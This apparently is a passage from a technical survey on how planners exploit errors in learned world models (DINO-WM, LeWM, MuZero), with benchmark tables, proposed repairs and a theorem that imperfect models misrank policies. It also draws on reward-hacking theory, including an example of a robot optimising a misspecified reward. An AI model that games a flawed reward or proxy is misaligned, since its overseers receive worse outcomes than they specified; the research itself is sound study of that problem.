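A decisive test would give a trained Go or chess model a uniform prior and run the same search twice, once with the learned dynamics and once with the true rules. If both searches did equally well, the learned model would be accurate far beyond the agent's own play. If only the search with the learned dynamics failed, MuZero's success in Go would depend much more on the prior than the published scaling curves suggest. The tic-tac-toe result makes the second outcome seem more likely.

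## DINO-WM and LeWM, where longer search finds worse plans

MuZero's policy prior keeps its search near familiar actions, and new games keep correcting its model. The latent world models DINO-WM and LeWM have neither safeguard. They are trained on a fixed set of recordings, and a planner then uses the finished model to search for actions that lead to a goal image. On one navigation task, the search finds many good plans within about a dozen rounds, but further rounds replace them with worse ones.

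### How these models plan

DINO-WM computes its latent states with a fixed, pretrained image encoder, whereas LeWM trains its encoder along with the rest of the model. A predictor network f takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, write the training loss for models like DINO-WM as the average over recorded steps of

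‖f(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²,

where zₜ and zₜ₊₁ are the encoded images before and after action aₜ. Planning then works as follows:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
2. For each candidate action sequence, apply the predictor repeatedly to get a final latent state.
3. Take the squared distance between that state and the encoded goal as the predicted cost.
4. Let CEM search for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost.

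On some tasks, the latent state also includes the agent's own position, and the cost includes its distance from the goal position.

DINO-WM and LeWM use no reward or value function. A user can set a new goal by supplying a new image, but the plan has to get close to the goal by its last step, because the planner has no estimate of what would happen after that.

### Success peaks after 11 rounds

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested the released versions of both models. In each of 30 iterations, CEM sampled 300 action sequences and resampled around the best 30. Both models predict one latent state for every block of five actions, and each plan had five blocks. After every iteration, the researchers executed CEM's current plan in the simulator from the same starting point. They compared its predicted cost with its true cost, which is the same distance computed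 from the image the simulator reached.

In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door in a wall. In TwoRoom, an agent moves between two rooms, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube.

| Task and model | Best success at any iteration | Success after 30 iterations | Problems solved at some iteration | Of these, failed by the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | 56% | 39% | 122 of 148 | 64 |
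| Cube, LeWM | 68% | 64% | 152 of 200 | 25 |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | 80% | 77% | 165 of 200 | 12 |

Success on Wall peaked after 11 iterations. Doubling the search to 60 iterations cut success further, to 28%. Predicted cost fell throughout and ended 30 to 200 times lower than it began, while true cost reached its minimum early and then rose.

On Wall, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single CEM iteration at a time and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was reflected in their true costs. By iteration 20, this had fallen to 44%. The other 56% was model error, so CEM was by then selecting mostly on error. This is probably because the surviving candidates had become similar in quality and differed mainly in their errors.

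The drop to 39% comes from searching three times as long as the released planner for Wall does, and from executing a single plan without replanning. The released planner stops after 10 iterations, just before the peak, and then replans. With those settings, CEM solved 88% of the problems by its second plan.

### The adversarial rate

An adversarial example is an input that someone has optimised until a network gets it confidently wrong, such as a pattern of coloured blocks that a classifier labels as a cat. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal and it doesn't. A planner's adversarial rate is

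(problems that some iteration's plan solves but the final plan fails) / (problems that some iteration's plan solves).

For CEM on Wall with DINO-WM, this rate is 52% (64/122). Across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, it ranged from 0% to 68%, with seven combinations at 14% or above and the other six at 8% or below. The two zeros were both for DINO-WM with CEM, on PushT (pushing a T-shaped block into position) and PointMaze (steering a ball through a maze). So the same kind of model with the same planner can be safe to search on one task and badly exploitable on another. The zeros come from only 46 and 50 solved problems, so a true rate of a few percent is possible.

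The rate overstates the harm because it counts a problem as solved if any of 30 plans works, so it would be positive even for a planner whose plans fluctuated without getting worse overall. On Cube, the final plan failed on 25 problems that an earlier plan had solved, but the number of problems solved fell by only about nine from its peak. Measuring the rate also requires returning to the same starting point 30 times, which is easy in a simulator but much harder with a robot.

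### Clipping and novelty scores

Some of the bad plans used larger actions than any in the training data, so Tian and colleagues tried clipping every sampled action to the training range. On Wall, this reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% and raised final success from 39% to 52%. On TwoRoom, the adversarial rate fell from 7% to 1%, but success also fell, from 77% to 70%. On Cube, only 3% of actions were outside the training range before clipping, and clipping left the adversarial rate at 16%. The bad plans there combined actions within the range into sequences that the model mispredicted.

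They also tried to detect bad plans with novelty scores, which measure how unusual a plan's predicted states are. In the table, 0.5 means the novelty score separates failing plans from working ones no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the final predicted state to the nearest training state | 0.47 | 0.46 |
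| Best other novelty score | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Novelty scores fail because they are computed from the predicted future, which the planner has optimised. On Wall, all but one of the bad plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image would be. Berger and colleagues saw something similar in the type of model Dreamer uses, where predictions drifted back towards familiar latent states.

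### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues propose a repair that compares each plan with the states the model predicts for it. A small network g infers the actions that would lead from one predicted state to the next. If a plan calls for large movements but the predicted states barely change, the inferred actions won't match the planned ones.

The network can't infer all five actions in a block, because many different blocks lead to the same state. Three steps right and two left end in the same place whatever their order. On TwoRoom, a network trained to infer single actions did no better than guessing their average, while one trained to infer their sum explained 96% of the variation. The method, called the round-trip check, therefore compares sums and gives CEM the cost

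predicted cost + λ · average of ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²,

where ẑₜ and ẑₜ₊₁ are the predicted states at the two ends of block t, and s(aₜ) is the sum of its planned actions. The method rescales λ in every iteration so that the penalty keeps a steady influence on the ranking.

The check only has to outweigh the advantage that the model's errors give a bad plan, so it doesn't have to identify every bad plan. Suppose a bad plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a mismatch of 0.5, while a good plan has a predicted cost of 0.3 and a mismatch of 0.1. The planner then picks the good plan if λ is above 0.5. The check would probably miss an error that leaves actions and predicted movement in agreement, such as a prediction that the agent walks through a wall at normal speed.

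The table shows how often the final plan succeeds with and without the check. JEPA-WM is another released world model, and MPPI (model predictive path integral control) is a planner like CEM that weights its samples by their scores. The adversarial rates for MPPI are for its average plan, while the success rates are for a sampled plan.

| Model, task and planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with the check |
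|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall, CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher, CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube, MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube, CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM, PushT, CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
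| JEPA-WM, PushT, CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT, CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze, CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check helped all seven planners with high adversarial rates, and the improvement was statistically significant for five of them. None of the other six improved significantly, and most did worse. The network took only 4.5 minutes to train for Wall and 15 for Cube, and it added only 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time, respectively.

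The check helps less with replanning. It still raised success from 70% to 81% on Cube, but only from 88% to 89% on Wall, where each search stopped after 10 iterations.

In a single long search on Wall, the check gave 76% success, compared with 61% for penalising disagreement among five predictors and 56% for stopping CEM at its best iteration. Even with the check, success on Wall dropped to 65% when the search ran for 60 iterations. The planner may have started to find plans that also exploit errors in the small network, but nobody tested this.

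### Wrong labels in the Wall data

Much of the exploitation on Wall comes from a mistake in the dataset. For every unit of action, the agent moves two units in the recorded images but only one in the stored position labels. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it predicted half the real change in position. Its error on held-out data looked normal because the held-out labels contained the same mistake.

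CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected labels, success after 30 iterations without any check rose from 39% to 82%, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. Fine-tuning on the original labels made almost no difference. The check suits this error well because CEM's final plans specified larger movements than the predicted states showed.

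The most dramatic result is therefore better evidence of a planner's ability to find a hidden data error than of how exploitable latent world models are in general. Four of the seven high adversarial rates come from Wall. The other three come from Cube and Reacher (moving a jointed arm to a target), which use different data, so the effect isn't confined to this error.

### When the search misses a good plan

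Two other papers from November 2026 show that many failures of these planners have a different cause. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked whether the model gave a task's known solution a lower cost than anything CEM had tried. If it did, the model had ranked the solution correctly and the search had missed it; otherwise, the model had overrated a bad plan.

With DINO-WM, the search had missed a better plan in 29 of 34 failures on PushT and 19 of 25 on Wall. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the model caused all 67 failures. The cost was sound, since it separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, on the same scale as the novelty scores, when computed from the images that the simulator reached. It scored 0.54 when computed from the model's predictions. Making the search four times larger raised DINO-WM's successes on PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96,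 but on Metaworld they went from 45 to 43 out of 112.

The Wall results are compatible with those of Tian and colleagues, because CEM's final plan can have a lower predicted cost than the working plan it found earlier but a higher predicted cost than an untried path through the door.

Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* that CEM misses good plans partly because it draws the five actions in a block independently. The actions partly cancel out, so the average movement per block varies only half as much as in the training data. Drawing one action and holding it for all five steps reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes across three models and three tasks. The researchers conclude that the released planners caused at least 55% of the reported failures, counting both missed plans and overrated ones.

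Holding actions reduced successes on PushT with JEPA-WM from 52 to 34 out of 96 when the planner executed its single best-scoring sample. In 24 of these tasks examined more closely, the median true cost was four times the predicted cost, and 35% of the movements were outside the training range. With CEM, which executes the average of its best samples, predicted and true costs were nearly equal. Averaging probably protects CEM here because no single extreme sample determines the plan.

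### Training on perturbed recordings

Agrawal and colleagues changed the model instead of the planner. They worked mainly with gradient-based planning, which failed on half-cheetah when Boney and colleagues used Adam without a penalty.

Their method, adversarial world modelling, continues training with the loss

max over δ of ‖f(zₜ + δ_z, aₜ + δ_a) − zₜ₊₁‖²,

where δ_z and δ_a are small changes to the latent state and the action. For each recorded step, the method estimates the changes that would damage the prediction most, then trains the model to predict the recorded outcome anyway. This smooths the cost, leaving fewer false minima for the planner to fall into. It also teaches the model to ignore small differences that might matter, and changes that are too large make planning worse.

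| Task | Gradient planning, original model | Gradient planning, retrained model | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | 76% | 66% |

These results include replanning. Gradient planning took about a tenth as long as CEM, and the retrained model also had a smaller gap between predicted and true cost.

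A more obvious remedy is to run the gradient planner, replay its actions in the simulator and train the model on the outcomes, much as an online agent corrects its model. When Agrawal and colleagues tried this, success on PointMaze rose to 88%, but PushT and Wall didn't improve. They conclude that missing data isn't necessarily the cause of the gap.

They also found almost no gap between predicted and true cost for CEM, and describe CEM as more robust to model error. They measured this on PointMaze, one of the two tasks where Tian and colleagues found an adversarial rate of zero for CEM, so the result doesn't apply to Wall.

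### Repairing a model from human preferences

People can often spot an impossible prediction even if they couldn't perform the task themselves. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose to use this ability. A person sees two imagined transitions and picks the more realistic one. If ℓ(A) is the log-probability that the model assigns to transition A, training adjusts the model so that

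P(A is more realistic than B) = 1 / (1 + exp[ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)])

agrees with the person's choices. The wording of the question matters. Asked which of two maze runs is better, people might choose one that takes a shortcut through a wall, which would reinforce the error.

RENEW collects preference labels for states where an ensemble of three models disagrees most. With 1,600 labels, it raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in a 10×10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when states were chosen at random. However, each preference carries little information. A model trained from scratch on preferences needed about a million labels to match one trained on 1,000 real transitions.

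The experiments so far test the training method more than the idea. The labels came from a program with access to the true dynamics, and the environments were small puzzles and simple control tasks. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement but did not test whether a planner still exploited the repaired model.

### Looking only three steps ahead

TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control, limits exploitation by planning only three steps ahead in latent space and adding a learned estimate of the value after those steps. It plans with MPPI and includes action sequences from a policy network among its samples. DINO-WM can't shorten its plans this way because it has no value function to estimate what follows the last planned step.

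*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) keeps the three-step horizon but makes only 15 model predictions per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2. It takes five action sequences from the policy, improves each with one gradient step and executes the first action of the best. It also subtracts a small penalty when the agent's value networks disagree. In tests on three tasks, longer horizons or more gradient steps sometimes made performance worse, which Spieler and Behnke suggest may result from model error.

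They also compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup and found only small differences, which they attribute to the short horizon and constant replanning. But they tested only one task, using a Dreamer-based version with a 15-step horizon, so the result is weak evidence about the three-step horizon.

As with short rollouts in offline learning, a short horizon makes the agent depend heavily on its value function. On Dog Run, a task with 38 action dimensions, Spieler and Behnke found that TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training and underestimated them by the end. Penalising disagreement among the value networks does not reliably fix this. When they added their disagreement penalty to trained TD-MPC2 agents, average scores dropped on all three sets of tasks, and the return fell from 5,037 to 399 on a task where a humanoid robot reaches for a point.

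## A proof that imperfect models can be exploited, and a safe planning horizon

Ensembles, short rollouts, uncertainty penalties and retraining all reduce model exploitation, but none reliably removes it. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, published in May 2026, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues prove that almost any error in a model's dynamics makes the model exploitable. They also calculate how far ahead an agent can plan before a serious mistake becomes possible.

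### Exploitation as a wrong ranking

The proof depends on how a model ranks policies. Write J(π) for the true return of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) for its predicted return. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

An agent that relies on the model would replace the better policy with the worse one. The definition assumes that the agent knows the reward function and that only the model's dynamics are wrong.

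Exploitability in this sense depends on whether the model misranks policies, not on whether it overrates them. A model that doubles every return makes predictions that are far too high, but it ranks every policy correctly and so isn't exploitable. A model can also misrank two policies without overrating either. Suppose it correctly predicts a return of 5 for a mediocre policy but predicts only 3 for an excellent one whose true return is 9. An agent that picks the mediocre policy gets exactly the return it expected.

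### Why almost every wrong model misranks something

The main theorem has three conditions:

- The returns vary between policies, both in the model and in the real environment.
- The model does not rank all the policies in the correct order.
- The set of policies contains an open subset, meaning that the agent can slightly change all the action probabilities of some policy, in any direction, and stay within the set.

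Under these conditions, the model misranks at least one pair of policies in the set. The last condition holds for the set of all policies, the set of policies with near-optimal returns, and the set of nearly deterministic policies. Restricting a planner to good policies therefore does not avoid the problem.

The argument is simplest if a policy can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two other policies throughout. If no policy is best in both the model and the environment, or none is worst in both, the model already misranks some pair of policies. Otherwise, one policy is best in both and another is worst in both. Suppose some policy π has the same true return as a 70:30 mix of the best and worst policies, but the same predicted return as a 50:50 mix. A 60:40 mix then has a lower true return than π but a higher predicted return.

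Ordinary policies can't do this, because they only set the probability of each action in each state. In a corridor, averaging the probabilities of "always go left" and "always go right" produces an agent that wanders at random. The proof for ordinary policies therefore looks at small changes in action probabilities. Take an action X in one state and an action Y in another:

| Change to the policy | Change in true return | Change in predicted return |
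|---|---|---|
| Raise the probability of X by 0.01 | +2 | +1 |
| Raise the probability of Y by 0.01 | +1 | +2 |
| Raise X by 0.01 and lower Y by 0.01 | +1 | −1 |

The last change makes the policy better but lowers its predicted return, so the old and new policies form a misranked pair.

A return's gradient is the direction in which it rises fastest. Wherever the gradients of the true and predicted returns point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. To avoid this, the gradients must point the same way throughout the open subset. Because each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, gradients that agree throughout the subset must also agree for all policies. The model would then rank every policy correctly, which the theorem's conditions rule out.

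The theorem does not apply to a model with wrong dynamics if its errors leave the ranking of policies unchanged, as in a value-equivalent model that gives every policy its true return.

### Reward hacking and finite sets of policies

The definition is adapted from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which concerns agents that know the dynamics but optimise the wrong reward. Suppose a person values three clean rooms equally but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. The robot then earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the person would prefer the two clean rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that such misrankings are also unavoidable on any set of policies that contains an open subset, unless the wrong reward is constant or ranks all the policies correctly.

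Their proof doesn't carry over to wrong models. A policy's return is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. A wrong reward function changes R but not F, so the return changes in a simple, linear way. Wrong dynamics change F itself, and the effect is no longer linear. The gradient argument works in both cases, so it also gives a new proof of the reward-hacking result.

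Any misranking caused by a wrong model can also arise from a wrong reward under the true dynamics. The wrong reward only has to favour whatever the worse policy does more often. But a wrong model can't produce every misranking that a wrong reward can. If a robot earns 1 for every press of a left button and nothing for a right button, no error in the dynamics can make "always press right" look better than "always press left".

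The analogy also fails for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that, apart from degenerate cases, every reward function has an imperfect substitute that misranks none of the policies in a given finite set. Gradually changing the true reward towards its opposite until two policies first tie produces such a substitute.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that a finite set of policies does not guarantee that an imperfect but harmless model exists. Their counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns 1 at every step and another earns 0 at every step, whatever the dynamics. The third earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so its return always falls between theirs. Every possible model therefore ranks the three policies correctly, so no model is both imperfect in its ranking and harmless. The example does not show that finite policy sets are dangerous.

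A finite set of candidates can be safe from exploitation. If the true returns of any two candidates differ by at least 1, and every predicted return is within 0.4 of the true return, the model ranks them all correctly. In a continuous range of policies, some returns are always closer together than the model's errors. CEM compares only a finite number of candidates at a time, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will ever compare a misranked pair.

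### The safe horizon

Most small misrankings do no harm, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a weaker property. A model is ε-exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that the true return of π is more than ε higher than that of π′, but the model's predicted return for π′ is more than ε higher than for π.

Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next state, over every state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model is not ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is at most

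H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The formula builds on a result by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, which limits how wrong a predicted return can be. In the worst case, the agent really earns 1 at every step, while the model has a probability δ of going wrong at each step and predicts no reward from then on. After t steps, the chance that it has not yet gone wrong is (1−δ)ᵗ. If h is the effective horizon, the true return is h and the prediction falls short by

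h − h/[1 + (h−1)δ].

Earlier versions of this bound counted the same lost probability repeatedly. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, they limited the error to 990, although no return can exceed 100. The new bound limits it to about 91.

If a model rates one policy more than ε above another when it is actually more than ε worse, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error must exceed ε. This cannot happen when the planning horizon is short enough to keep every error at or below ε.

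With ε = 1, the safe horizon simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. The table also shows the horizon if the agent tolerates a misranking of 10% of the largest possible return. This horizon follows from the same error limit.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon, tolerating 1 | Safe horizon, tolerating 10% of the maximum return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

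Reducing the model error a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, extends the safe horizon only about ninefold, from 11 to 101. This is partly because a fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the horizon grows. A misranking of 1 is 9% of the largest possible return at a horizon of 11, but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the tolerance grows with the largest possible return, the same reduction in error extends the horizon about 92-fold.

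An example shows that the formula can't be improved without further assumptions. An agent earns 1 per step and has two buttons, one safe and one with a 1% chance per press of ending the rewards permanently. The model swaps the buttons, so δ = 0.01. At an effective horizon of 11, always pressing the safe button is worth 11 and always pressing the risky one is worth 10, but the model predicts the reverse, a misranking of exactly 1.

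### Shorter horizons when data is scarce

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain that shorter horizons help when a model is inaccurate because they reduce overfitting. When the discount factor γ used for planning is 0, only immediate rewards matter, and only one policy can be optimal, whatever the dynamics. As γ approaches 1, more policies could be optimal under some dynamics. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies could be. A longer horizon therefore increases the number of bad policies that planning with an inaccurate model could select.

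Suppose the agent has n samples of every state-action pair, and γₑ is the discount factor that measures its true performance. With probability at least 1 − p, the loss from planning with γ instead is at most

R_max · (γₑ − γ)/[(1−γₑ)(1−γ)] + 2R_max/(1−γ)² · √[ln(2SAN/p)/(2n)],

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the cost of being short-sighted, which falls as γ rises. The second is the cost of model error, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

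The bound correctly predicts that the best γ rises with the amount of data, but it greatly overestimates how much data is needed to plan ahead. Arumugam and colleagues calculated it for random ten-state environments, where it gives γ = 0 as the best choice with fewer than 50,000 samples per state-action pair, and the full 0.99 with more than 900,000. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, agents had only 5 to 50 recorded episodes of ten steps each, yet the best γ averaged roughly 0.4 to 0.65, an effective horizon of two or three steps.

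Jiang and colleagues also found a way to choose γ without further trials in the environment. They split the data into three parts, planned with a model built from two of them, and scored the resulting policy in a model built from the third. They repeated this for each part and chose the γ with the highest average score, which gave results close to those of the best fixed γ at every dataset size. This worked in small environments where the data came from random actions. In a larger task, both models could lack data on the same actions.

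Newer planners show a similar trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) reports a test that varied only how far ahead CEM planned with an already trained latent world model. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 9% to 86% lower than at the standard six steps.

Poor long-range planning doesn't always come from model error. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of LeWM on TwoRoom and found that the one with the smallest one-step prediction error was the worst at reaching distant goals. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) traces such failures to the objective that the planner minimises. With the usual objective, success fell from 94% for goals 25 steps away to 26% for goals 100 steps away. With a learned objective based on how long a goal takes to reach, the same model succeeded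 98% of the time at both distances.

### Does the planner reach a misranked policy?

The theorem proves that a misranked pair exists, but a planner may never encounter it. Skalse and colleagues likewise write that hackability of rewards is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In the example with actions X and Y, a planner that follows the gradient of the predicted return would raise X by 0.01 and Y by 0.02. This would increase the predicted return by 5 and the true return by 4. The planner improves the policy despite the model's error because following the gradient does not lead it to take the step that separates the misranked pair.

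Other planners do reach misranked policies. Arumugam and colleagues trained a model of Lunar Lander on 40,000 episodes and then trained policy networks of different sizes inside it. Larger networks earned steadily higher predicted returns, but beyond about 250 hidden units their true returns fell. Limiting the policy network's size therefore reduced what Arumugam and colleagues call planner overfitting, much as a shorter horizon does.

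A more powerful optimiser doesn't always increase model exploitation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared gradient-based and sampling-based planners on a navigation task. All of them overestimated their returns by about 2 to 2.6, and the paper found no evidence that combining gradients with sampling led to more exploitation than sampling alone. The shared overestimate probably came from the value function, which was trained to be optimistic.

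The theorem also doesn't establish how large the loss is. In two exploitable examples with a maximum return of 10, Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured misrankings of 0.66 and 4.35, while the safe-horizon formula allowed up to 8.79 and 8.52. They varied only one action probability, which was the same in every state, so a search over all policies might find larger misrankings.

Lobel and Parr give a more useful guarantee by combining their limit on prediction errors with the rule that an unrestricted planner loses at most twice the largest error. With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11, the agent loses at most 2 out of a possible 11. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) similarly counts optimising the wrong reward as reward hacking only if it makes the agent do worse than a reference policy. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that this work could help refine their own definition. For an offline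 agent, a natural reference would be the policy that collected the data.

Applying the safe horizon to a real robot is difficult. The theory covers only finite numbers of states and actions, whereas joint angles and speeds are continuous. The model error δ is also a worst case over all states and actions, including ones the agent never encounters, so held-out data can't establish it. In a deterministic environment, a model whose predictions of the next state are always slightly off has δ = 1, a problem the MBPO bounds share. With ε = 1, the safe horizon is then only two steps.

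The theorem also doesn't apply directly to MuZero. It compares two sets of dynamics over the same states, with the same known reward function, whereas MuZero learns its own latent states and rewards. To prove a similar theorem for MuZero, one would first have to define what return its latent model predicts for each policy in the real environment.
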